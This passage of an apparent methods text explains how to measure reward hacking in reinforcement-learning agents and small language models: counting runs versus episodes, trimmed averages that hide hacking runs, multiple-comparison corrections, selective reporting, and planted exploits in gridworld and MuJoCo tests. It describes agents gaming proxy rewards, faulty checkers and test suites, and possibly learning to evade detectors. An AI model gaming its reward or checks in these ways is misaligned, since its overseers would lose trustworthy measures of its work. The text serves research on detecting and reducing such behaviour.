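| Runs, none of which hacked | Hack rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
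| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

(The 28% given earlier for ten runs is the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation.)

Four runs per group are enough to show that a remedy has an effect if hacking occurs in every run without the remedy and in no run with it. But showing with 95% confidence that the hack rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no hacking. Opryshko and colleagues trained ten agents per task with MCVL, so even if none of the ten hacked on a given task, the true hack rate could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

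### A thousand episodes from ten agents

Test episodes take little compute, so an experimenter who has trained ten agents can test each on 100 episodes and report a hack rate from 1,000 observations. These observations are not independent, because all the episodes from one agent share its initial weights, its training history and any exploit it found. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of treating them as independent "pseudoreplication". His example is a network simulation with a million data packets but only one run, which counts as a single experiment.

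A standard formula gives the size of the problem. For k runs with m episodes each and a correlation of ρ between episodes from the same run, the data are worth

n_eff = k · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent episodes. With 10 runs, 100 episodes per run and a correlation of 0.9, this is 1,000 / 90.1, or about 11. A correlation of about 0.9 would arise if half the agents hacked in 97% of their episodes and the other half in 3%. Testing each agent on 10,000 episodes instead of 100 would raise the total to 100,000, but these would still be worth only about 11 independent episodes.

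The Boat Race environment has no randomness at test time. If the trained agent's policy is also deterministic, every test episode is identical, so a hundred episodes count as one observation.

Choosing the wrong unit can drastically change a p-value. The three analyses below all use the data from the invented trap-cell experiment:

| Unit of observation | Baseline | With remedy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
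| Each episode, treated as independent | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | About 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Each run's share of hacking episodes (Welch's t-test) | Mean 60% | Mean 30% | 0.03 |
| Whether each run ever hacks (Fisher's test) | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.63 |

The first analysis is wrong for a claim about the training method. The other two are both legitimate, but they test for different effects. The second gives moderate evidence that the remedy lowers an agent's average hack rate, and the third gives very weak evidence that it makes an agent less likely to hack at all.

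Krishnamachari's usual solution is to reduce each independent run to one number, such as its share of hacking episodes, and calculate every interval and test from those numbers. A bootstrap should resample whole runs, not episodes.

### When episodes are the right unit

Episodes are the right unit of observation if the claim is about one agent. Suppose a company has trained a warehouse robot and wants to know how often that robot will hide a damaged box. Another training run would produce a different robot, whose behaviour is irrelevant here. The company should test the existing robot on many episodes with different evaluation seeds. If it never hides a box in 1,000 independent episodes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its hack rate is 0.3%. This bound applies only to that robot under the tested conditions, and retraining would require a new test.

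Sometimes one observation is an environment rather than a run or an episode. Osei's claim that hiding dirt earns as much reward as removing it is about rooms, so the 20 room layouts are 20 observations. A claim about training in unfamiliar rooms would need both new training seeds and new layouts, because training ten agents in the same room can't show how much results differ between rooms.

Suppose an experimenter repairs a learned reward function once and then trains nine agents on it. The nine runs show how much agents differ under that reward function, but not whether a second repair attempt would have worked equally well. To test the repair method, the experimenter would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the repair, nine times.

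### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a method of this kind and later tripled their number of runs. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from the designer's faulty proxy reward and learns a correction g to add to it. The method works in rounds:

1. Train an agent on the current reward, which is the proxy plus the correction learned so far.
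2. Record episodes from this agent and from a reference policy, which needn't be good at the task.
3. Show pairs of episodes, one from each policy, to a judge who picks the better one.
4. Adjust g to fit all the judgements so far, and repeat.

Many corrections could fit the same judgements, so PBRR penalises any correction to episodes that the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, PBRR penalises changes to the preferred episode, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. For example, if an agent earns a high proxy reward by making dry tomatoes look watered, the judge prefers an episode in which the agent really watered some tomatoes, and the correction lowers the reward for faking it.

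Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with methods that learn a reward from scratch or repair the proxy reward in other ways. They ran the comparison in a tomato-watering gridworld and in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. All four environments have a known true reward, which they used to simulate the judge. The simulated judge usually, but not always, picks the episode with the higher true return. They rescaled true return so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.

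The main plots show the mean of three runs, with bands for the standard error. These bands make the mean look much more precise than it is. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the mean.

To check that the results weren't due to lucky seeds, the experimenters added six runs per method in each environment, bringing the total to nine. Each run repeats the whole procedure with new initial weights, chance events, episodes for judging and simulated judgements, so it counts as one observation for a claim about the method. To save computation, they used fewer rounds than in the main experiment in three of the four environments. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread, going from three runs to nine shrinks a 95% confidence interval to about a third of its width, partly because the estimate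 of the spread also improves.

With nine runs, PBRR significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round in every environment except traffic, one of the four tested. No rival significantly outperformed PBRR in any environment once the judging had begun. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even the non-significant comparisons "still favor PBRR", because its average was never lower than any rival's from the second round of judging onward.

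This pattern is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because successive rounds build on the same nine runs. A method that gets lucky seeds can stay ahead for many rounds, with each round adding little new evidence. Counting a win in "at least one round" also creates a multiple comparisons problem, because it gives a method several chances to succeed.

Finding no significant loss isn't strong evidence either. With nine runs per group, an ordinary t-test would miss a difference of one standard deviation about half the time. Krishnamachari explains that to claim equal performance, researchers need to choose a margin in advance, such as 2% of the baseline's score, and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. The traffic results are compatible with PBRR performing modestly better, the same or modestly worse.

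Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues seem to judge significance by whether the two methods' separate 95% intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than testing the difference directly. If two means have equal standard errors, they must be about 3.9 standard errors apart for their intervals to separate, but only 2.8 apart for the difference to be significant. Some of the non-significant comparisons might therefore be significant in a direct test. However, the intervals are probably too narrow, because they are bootstrapped from nine runs. An interval for the difference would avoid the overly strict rule, but it would probably still be too narrow.

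### When the average drops the hacking runs

The nine-run analysis uses the interquartile mean (IQM), which here drops the two best and two worst runs and averages the middle five, limiting the influence of extreme scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose it because the returns were "heavy-tailed or bimodal" in several settings, meaning that a few runs had extreme scores or the runs formed two clusters.

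For a study of reward hacking, those extreme scores may be the most important result. Suppose that seven of nine agents do the task well and score 0.9, while two hack and score −1:

| Hacking runs out of nine | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A method that hacks in two of nine runs therefore has the same IQM as one that never hacks. Pooling four environments with nine runs each gives 36 scores, and the IQM drops the lowest nine, so a method could even hack in every run of one environment without lowering its summary score.

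Krishnamachari warns about this in his advice on outliers, writing that "tail values may be the point" and that trimming them redefines the metric. He is writing about slow responses in computer systems, but the argument applies at least as well to hacking. He also advises against excluding any run because of its outcome. The IQM does exclude runs by outcome, though it applies the same fixed rule to every method. Leike and colleagues went further by discarding only the worst quarter of their A2C runs in the gridworlds.

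The IQM is still reasonable to use because it measures how well a method typically performs, and it drops the best runs as well as the worst, so it doesn't automatically make a method look better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the rival methods were less stable than PBRR in three of the four environments, so dropping the worst runs may even have helped the rivals more.

The confidence interval also reflects some of the information that the IQM discards. In the example with two hacking runs, about a third of bootstrap resamples contain three or more hacking runs, which lowers their IQM. The 95% interval therefore extends from −0.24 to 0.90, with the estimate of 0.90 at its upper end. A careful reader would notice the lopsided interval but couldn't tell whether two agents had hacked or had merely learned poorly.

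### Showing the worst runs

The simplest alternative is to plot every run as a separate point, which Krishnamachari recommends for up to 20 runs. Two agents at −1 are obvious in a plot of nine points. A paper can still report the IQM beside the plot, along with the number of hacking runs and an upper bound on the hack rate. A difference in the number of hacking runs may not be statistically significant (two out of nine against none out of nine gives p = 0.47 with Fisher's test), but readers would at least know that the method sometimes fails.

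A tail average is the mean of the worst share of runs, such as the worst fifth. In the example, the two worst of nine runs average −1, so the hacking dominates the result. Because a tail average uses only a few runs, it needs a much larger experiment to be precise. It also looks fine if none of the trained agents happens to hack.

Some papers may prefer to report the worst run. This is easy to understand, but it makes a method look worse the more runs it has. If one agent in 20 hacks, there is a 14% chance that the worst of three runs is a hack and a 64% chance that the worst of 20 is. Worst runs are therefore comparable only between methods with the same number of runs. The worst run should be the one with the lowest true return, since the run with the lowest proxy return may be an agent that failed to find the exploit.

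## Multiple comparisons, selection and headline percentages

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false positive to one in 20 for a single comparison, but studies of reward hacking rarely make just one. Testing three remedies in four environments, on five measures and at four checkpoints (versions of the agent saved at different points in training), gives 3 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 240 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the remedies had any effect, about 12 comparisons would still be significant on average.

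These 240 tests form a family of comparisons, which is the set of all tests that could have given a paper a result to report. It includes tests that the experimenter ran but never wrote up. For m independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty.

Tests on the same runs are correlated, since an agent that rarely enters a trap does well on several measures of hacking at once. Compared with independent tests, this lowers the chance of at least one false positive but leaves the average number unchanged, so false positives come in clusters. One lucky set of seeds can make a useless remedy look good on four measures, which readers may mistake for four separate confirmations.

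### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests and a 5% level, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. This keeps the chance of any false positive among the six, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The limit holds however the tests are correlated.

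Holm's method controls the same error rate and finds at least as many effects:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the ones before it are significant.

The thresholds can relax because, if the effects already accepted are real, fewer tests remain that could produce a false positive.

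The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant:

1. Sort the p-values as before.
2. Compare the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that meets its threshold. That one and all smaller ones are significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. Because 0.04 is below 0.05, the procedure counts both results as significant. Holm's method counts neither as significant, because it starts with the smaller p-value and stops when 0.03 exceeds 0.025. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

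Which error rate to control depends on the claim. If researchers will report success when their remedy works in any one of 15 environments, a single false positive is enough to mislead, so the family-wise error rate matters. A researcher screening 100 suspected exploits for closer study can tolerate a few false leads, so the false discovery rate fits better.

Correcting for multiple comparisons takes fewer extra runs than researchers may expect. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80% power takes about 16 runs per group for a single test, and about 30 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. But very small experiments may be unable to pass a corrected test. With five runs per group, the smallest p-value Fisher's exact test can produce is 0.0079, so in a family of seven or more tests no result can pass Bonferroni, even if every baseline agent hacks and no agent with the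 remedy does. Correction also can't make up for a flawed measure, as the trap counts for Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting showed.

### Six p-values from 600 runs

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, MuJoCo tasks and gridworlds, and analysed 15,247 episodes. They retitled the paper *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* when they revised it in January 2026. The 54.6% reduction and the other figures discussed here appear in the original version of July 2025.

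In one experiment, Shihab and colleagues varied three properties of the reward function, each at two levels: density (how often the agent receives reward), alignment (how closely the reward matches the true objective) and complexity. They ran all eight combinations in five purpose-built environments with 15 seeds each, for 600 runs in total. They reported p-values for the three properties and for three interactions, which show whether the effect of one property depends on another.

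| Effect on hacking frequency | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Below 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Alignment | Below 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Complexity | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Alignment × complexity | 0.012 | 0.0083 (fails) | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Density × alignment | 0.021 | 0.0083 (fails) | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
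| Density × complexity | 0.089 | 0.0083 (fails) | 0.0500 (fails) | 0.0500 (fails) |

Three effects survive Bonferroni. Five survive Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, the same five that were significant before any correction.

Testing three properties, each at two levels, gives seven effects, but the published table omits the three-way interaction. If Shihab and colleagues tested it and found no significant effect, Holm's threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value drops to 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the density × alignment interaction is no longer significant. They describe this interaction as "synergistic protection" from combining dense rewards with well-aligned ones. The separate effects of density and alignment are much safer because their p-values are below 0.001, which passes a Bonferroni correction for up to 50 tests.

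The paper doesn't name the test or its unit of observation, and the p-value it reports for complexity is larger than the effect size would suggest. Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, is 0.67 for complexity. If each run counted as one observation, 300 runs per group would give t = 0.67 × √(300/2) ≈ 8.2 and a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵. The reported 0.003 corresponds to about 42 observations per group. Treating dependent episodes as independent doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it would have made the p-value even smaller. The test may have averaged over seeds or allowed for differences between the five environments, or either the effect size or the p-value may be wrong.

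Other comparisons in the paper have no p-values. Shihab and colleagues sort the emergence of hacking into gradual, sudden and intermittent patterns, and report "significant correlations" between algorithms and patterns. They highlight three of the 15 possible combinations of five algorithms and three patterns. For example, 34% of A3C's patterns were sudden, compared with an average of 24%.

### Who labelled the hacking

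Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, and their agreement was high. For the remaining 13,091, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this "introduces circularity", and they calculate the detectors' accuracy only from the expert-labelled episodes. On those episodes, the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacking.

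Circular labels could matter more for the 54.6% reduction than for the detectors' accuracy. The paper describes expert labelling only for its first study, so the detectors probably counted the hacking in the mitigation experiments too. Suppose a remedy left the true amount of hacking unchanged but made it subtler, so the detectors found 37% of it instead of 81.7%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured reduction would be about 55%. Shihab and colleagues warn that agents in real use may learn to evade detectors. If experts labelled episodes from before and after the remedy without knowing which were which, their labels would show whether this had happened.

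The choice of episodes also affects the hack rate. Ten seeds for each pairing of 15 environments and five algorithms would make 750 runs, so the 15,247 episodes would average about 20 per run. But the paper reports that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800, so the 15,247 episodes must be a sample from longer training. A sample with more late episodes would contain more hacking.

### Why "up to" inflates a percentage

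Suppose a remedy truly cuts hacking by 40% in each of five environments, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The largest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum is 40 + 1.16 × 15, or about 57%. A paper could truthfully report a reduction of "up to 57%" for a remedy that achieves 40% everywhere. With 15 environments, the expected maximum rises to 66%. Four times as many runs would halve the error and lower the expected maximum for five environments to 49%.

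The smallest of the five estimates would average about 23% and is just as informative as the largest. Reporting all five with their intervals avoids the problem.

In the abstract of Shihab and colleagues, the techniques reduce hacking "by up to 54.6%". This is the highest of five results:

| Technique | Reduction in hacking | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | −5.7% |
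| Reward rebalancing | 32.4% | −3.2% |
| Multi-objective rewards | 41.3% | −6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | −8.4% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | −9.1% |

The inflation is probably milder here than in the invented example, because researchers would naturally expect a combined approach to do best before seeing the data. But the paper gives no intervals for these reductions, so readers can't tell whether the combination really beats adversarial training.

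The 54.6% reduction isn't the largest in the paper. In three simulated applications (a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot), hacking fell from between 11.6% and 18.7% of episodes to between 2.9% and 4.2%. Even the lowest starting figure and the highest final one give a reduction of about 64%. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that 54.6% represents favourable conditions.

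Reporting only significant results inflates estimates in a similar way. With five runs per group, an observed difference must be at least about 1.5 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is one standard deviation, most experiments won't produce a significant result, and those that do will usually overstate the difference.

### Selection that no correction repairs

Correcting the significance threshold for multiple comparisons makes it harder to declare a result significant, but it doesn't shrink an inflated estimate. Nobody can correct for choices that a paper doesn't disclose.

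Dropping seeds is the simplest such choice. An experimenter who trains ten agents and reports the best five raises the average by about 0.74 standard deviations. Even one seed can reverse a finding. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small language model to multiply single digits, with an automatic checker that also accepts certain wrong answers. They measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the questions. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every question, this share rose from 0.128 before training to a mean of 0.160 over ten seeds. One seed collapsed and finished at 0.56. Without it, the mean would have been 0.114, and the experiment would have shown a fall. Li and colleagues kept the seed and printed all ten values.

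The gap between two learning curves also widens and narrows by chance during training, so an experimenter who picks the checkpoint where it is widest will overstate the effect, even if every number is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem in CURL's Atari scores, which were the best of ten evaluations.

Tuning only the new method also gives it an unfair advantage. If an experimenter tries 20 equally good settings, and each score has a random error of 5 points, the best will look about 9 points better than it is. The score of a baseline tested at one setting isn't inflated this way. Experimenters can correct for this by tuning both methods equally and then retraining each from new seeds at its chosen setting, which removes the part of the score that was due to luck.

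Choosing the measure afterwards can matter more than any of these, as the range from 25% to 90% in the trap-cell experiment shows.

Finally, an experimenter may keep adding runs and stop at the first significant result. If the remedy has no effect, testing after every five runs per group, up to five times, raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. With no limit on the number of runs, a significant result will eventually appear. Even testing at five runs and once more at ten, as in the HalfCheetah comparison in *How Many Random Seeds?*, gives false positives about 8% of the time. Experimenters who plan their interim tests in advance can correct for them by using a stricter significance threshold, about 0.016 for five equally spaced tests.

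### Seed caps and preregistration

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer and allotted ten seeds to each condition. They tried to increase the number of seeds for every condition, but only one ran past ten. Their analysis code therefore loads at most ten seeds per condition, whatever the results, and the extra runs don't count towards any published number. Readers can check this in the released code and raw results. The cap covers only the main experiment, and two smaller ones used five and three seeds.

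They also fixed a rule for choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. For every method, they took the smallest learning rate whose final reward from the checker was within 0.001 of the best. The rule uses only this proxy reward, so the experimenters couldn't pick a learning rate for its hacking results. They call the rule conservative because smaller updates tend to leave the share of wrong answers closer to its starting value, but this means it can favour settings where hacking grows less.

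The choice of learning rate greatly affected the result. When every question accepted the same wrong answer, the rule selected a learning rate of 0.001, at which the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose by 0.028. At 0.003, the reward was just as good by the rule's standard, but the share rose by 0.600. A researcher who chose the learning rate after seeing the results could have reported either almost no change in hacking or a large increase. Li and colleagues report the results for every learning rate.

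Even so, their abstract reports a difference of "up to 38 points" in true accuracy between two repairs to the checker that removed equally many errors. That figure comes from the higher learning rate. At the learning rate they select under their own rule, the difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 13.

Preregistration extends the same idea to a whole study by recording the hypotheses and analysis before the data exist. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered a comparison of small language models trained to write code. One group earned reward for passing a test suite that accepts some wrong programs, and the other for passing a larger set of extra tests. Before the main training runs, Zhang fixed the number of seeds, the number of training steps, and the largest loss of ability that would count as negligible (1.5 percentage points). The group with the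 extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference, so the loss from the faulty tests was within the limit.

Zhang also reported that two checks of whether the study could identify genuinely wrong code had failed. The first, required by the plan, was a hand check of 24 programs. In the second, which replaced it, later evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had passed the faulty tests and failed the extra ones, using written rules that did not count a program as wrong if the extra tests were at fault. Revisions to the rules could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong, which would weaken the claim that training had rewarded bad code. The share of genuinely wrong programs fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Researchers who must change a measure after seeing data could copy this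 design.

### Exploratory results

Some researchers object that exploratory work needs no correction as long as the paper labels it as exploratory. Its purpose is to find ideas worth testing, so a false lead wastes one follow-up experiment, while a strict threshold could cause researchers to miss a real effect. The number of comparisons is also hard to define when the experimenter decides what to look at along the way. Correction can even discourage openness, since researchers who report all 50 comparisons face a stricter threshold than those who report five and omit the rest.

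Zhang marks every claim as confirmatory or exploratory, and also estimates how much freedom the exploratory analysis had. One exploratory result was that models trained on the faulty tests improved less on new tasks whose original tests were also faulty. The gap was 1.60 points and had the same sign for all five seeds. Zhang then repeated the analysis under 106 ways of drawing the line between faulty and sound tasks. The original choice ranked 43rd by t-statistic, so it was not the one that made the result look strongest. After correction for the 106 alternatives, the p-value was 0.091, 0.094 or 0.393, depending on how the correction simulated chance. These p-values are still too low, because the alternatives varied only one of the choices open to Zhang. The result also did not replicate cleanly in two other models.

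An exploratory label is useful only if it accompanies the result wherever the result is reported. Shihab and colleagues say that their detector-labelled figures are for "exploratory pattern analysis only", but their discussion section presents the same figures as findings, including hack rates of 28.9% for A3C and 19.3% for SAC. They also write that environments with discrete actions have "31.2% higher hacking rates than continuous control", but 31.2% is the detector-labelled hack rate for Atari games. The rate for MuJoCo tasks was 18.4%, so the Atari rate was 12.8 percentage points, or about 70%, higher.

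In a gridworld, an experimenter usually has enough compute to test an exploratory result properly. They can write down the one promising comparison, including its measure and checkpoint, then train new agents from new seeds and test once. That test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many came before it, because the new runs weren't used to choose it.

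## What gridworld and MuJoCo tests leave out

Retraining with new seeds can confirm that a remedy reduces reward hacking in one gridworld. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim about a whole population of tasks, for example that the remedy reduces reward hacking in general. A new seed changes the agent's initial weights and exploration, but the board, the reward function and the exploit stay the same.

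### Why more seeds can't replace more tasks

Suppose an experimenter tests a remedy on T tasks with n seeds each. For every seed they train one agent with the remedy and one without, and record the fall in hack rate. The true average fall differs between tasks, with variance σ_b². Results from individual seeds scatter around their task's average, with variance σ_w². If the tasks are a random sample from the population, the overall average has variance

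σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(T · n).

Extra seeds shrink only the second term.

Suppose the reduction in hacking has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between tasks and 40 between seeds within a task. In an experiment with three tasks and 100 seeds per task, hacking falls by an average of 50 points. The variance of that average is 400/3 + 1,600/300, or about 139, so the standard error is 11.8 points. With only three tasks, the t multiplier is 4.30, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 101 points, which includes both no effect and complete prevention.

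| Design | Seeds in total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, 10 seeds each | 30 | ±59 points |
| 3 tasks, 100 seeds each | 300 | ±51 points |
| 3 tasks, unlimited seeds | – | ±50 points |
| 30 tasks, 10 seeds each | 300 | ±9 points |

A stratified bootstrap over the same 300 seeds would give an interval of about ±4.5 points, because it resamples seeds and keeps the three tasks fixed. That interval is correct for a claim about those three tasks.

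Hack rates vary a lot between tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted four kinds of exploit in text games for language models, and average hack rates ranged from 3.8% to 34.8% depending on the kind of exploit. The effect of a remedy may vary less than the hack rate does.

The formula is optimistic in one respect, because researchers don't choose test tasks at random. They choose tasks where the base learner hacks within a practical amount of training, which leaves out exploits that are slow to learn or hard to recognise.

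### One exploit, known in advance

In most of these tests, the experimenter plants the exploit and then develops the remedy against it. Opryshko and colleagues describe several early versions of MCVL that failed to prevent some hacks. In one, the algorithm compared the two forecast policies over too few steps, so a hacking policy that stood still scored higher than a non-hacking one that first had to cross low-reward cells. In another, it failed to detect the second hack in an episode because the replay buffer no longer held the steps leading up to it. They fixed the first problem by scoring both policies over more steps and the second by restarting the episode after every rejection.

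These repairs are sensible, but the researchers could make them only because they knew what the hack looked like. A designer facing an unknown hack wouldn't see the failure. The final result therefore partly measures how well a method can be tuned to prevent a known hack.

Some settings also depend on the size of the exploit. MCVL's threshold for checking a surprising reward, for example, is 2.0 points in Ant and HalfCheetah. The planted bonuses are at least 4,000 points per step in Ant and 230 in HalfCheetah, so they always trigger a check. An exploit worth 1.5 extra points per step could earn 1,500 points in a 1,000-step episode without triggering one. Setting the threshold to zero would close this gap but require more computation.

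Most test environments contain a single planted exploit, so blocking it gives little information about whether the agent would use a different one. An agent that can't use the exploit with the highest reward may turn to the one with the second highest. Blocking one exploit would therefore reduce hacking by 100% in an environment with no others, but might not reduce it at all in an environment with two.

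Agents also find exploits that nobody planted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt rewarded agents flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on. Large training environments for language models need constant repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during one training run, some for leaked answers and some for broken tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to search for exploits and repairing the environments until the agent found no more.

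A stricter toy test would keep some exploits secret from the remedy's designers. One group of researchers would develop the remedy and fix its settings, and a second group would then plant several kinds of exploits. The hack rate on those exploits would show whether the remedy works beyond the case the first group had in mind.

### Whether the agent finds the exploit

An agent must find an exploit before it can learn to use it, so

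share of hacking runs = P(finds the exploit) × P(learns to use it, once found).

A remedy can reduce reward hacking by making the agent less likely to find an exploit or less likely to use one it has found. If the remedy makes the agent explore less, hacking falls even though the agent would use the exploit as readily as before.

In Reacher, the robot-arm task from the MCVL experiments, the measured hack rate can depend heavily on whether the learner discovers the exploit during training. The target moves at the start of each episode, and the base learner typically finds the hidden button when the target happens to land inside the region that triggers it. Suppose this happens in one episode in 1,000. The main experiment lasts 200,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes, so about 98% of runs would include such an episode. If training stopped after 500 episodes, only about 39% would, and the baseline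 hack rate could be far lower with the same algorithm and exploit.

A remedy that mainly delays the discovery of an exploit can fail in a system that runs for much longer than the test, since rare discoveries become likely given enough time. Experimenters can separately measure whether agents use an exploit once they find it by starting some episodes right beside it, with both the baseline and the remedy. If hacking returns in those episodes, the remedy had mainly delayed discovery.

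### Three ways to build a hacking test in MuJoCo

A standard MuJoCo task has only one reward function, so researchers have to create a difference between the proxy and the true objective, which they have done in three ways.

| Change | Example | What counts as hacking | What a reduction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | Hidden button in Reacher | Collecting the bonus | Agents avoid this one event |
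| Altered weights | HalfCheetah with a larger penalty for effort | A worse balance of speed and effort than the designer wanted | Agents come closer to the intended balance |
| Return threshold | Walker2d with a cut-off of 110 | Scoring above the cut-off | Agents score lower |

Adding a bonus to the reward gives the clearest evidence of hacking, because the experimenter knows exactly when the agent collects the bonus and can still use the original reward as the true score. But a lower true score can reflect poor learning as well as hacking. In Ant, the base learner trained with the bonus earned a lower evaluation return than the Oracle, and Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing high contact forces made its policies unstable. Counting the steps that triggered the bonus would distinguish agents that exploited it from agents that tried to and fell over.

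Altered weights on reward terms are closer to the mistakes that designers make. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) tests a method for handling badly chosen auxiliary rewards. It uses HalfCheetah with the effort penalty at its default weight and at four times that weight. The default version is a control that shows whether the method does harm when the reward was already fine.

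The hack is hard to identify because no single event marks it. Suppose a robot that spends effort e runs at speed 2√e, and the designer wants to maximise speed minus effort. The best choice is e = 1, which gives a speed of 2 and a score of 1. If the proxy gives effort four times the weight, the best choice under the proxy is e = 1/16. The robot then runs at 0.5, and its true score is about 0.44. A robot that had learned badly could have the same score. Plotting speed against effort would distinguish the two, because the robot that optimises the proxy gets the most speed possible for its effort, while the one that learned badly wastes some.

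The choice of true weights is also debatable. Shihab and colleagues scored four MuJoCo tasks on energy efficiency, although the standard reward functions mainly favor forward movement. Three researchers and two practitioners chose the true objectives over several rounds of rating, and a choice needed at least 80% agreement. Their agreement makes the choice less arbitrary, but a robot that uses a lot of energy to run fast is still doing what the standard reward was written to encourage.

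A return threshold provides the weakest evidence of reward hacking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, for example, good walking can also exceed the Walker2d cut-off.

### Agents of different capability

Toy experiments usually hold the agent's capability fixed. MCVL's gridworld agents, for example, all used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. A stronger agent may be able to carry out exploits that a weaker one can't, so a remedy that works on a weak agent may fail on a stronger one.

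In 2022 Pan and colleagues varied agents' capability directly. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four environments, trained agents on each, and scored them on a separate true reward. In their main experiments they changed the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Misspecified rewards | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
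| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway among human drivers. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. In an invented example, merging puts one controlled car and 20 others at 28 metres per second, so the average is 28. If the controlled car stops and the others travel at 30, the average rises to 28.6, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

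Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions. They matter for toy tests because an experimenter who tried only small networks would see neither hacking nor any warning of it. Increasing capability in other ways had similar effects. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more infection testing lowered it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward under a proxy that had seemed harmless when only network size varied.

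It is less certain how abrupt the changes were, because Pan and colleagues don't report how many seeds they trained at each size. Suppose the chance of hacking rises steadily across four sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%, and every agent either hacks or doesn't. With one run per size, there is a 54% chance that the results look like a clean switch, with every agent below some size behaving well and every agent above it hacking. The sharp threshold would then be an accident of the seeds, even though the change in behaviour was real. Several runs at each size would distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise.

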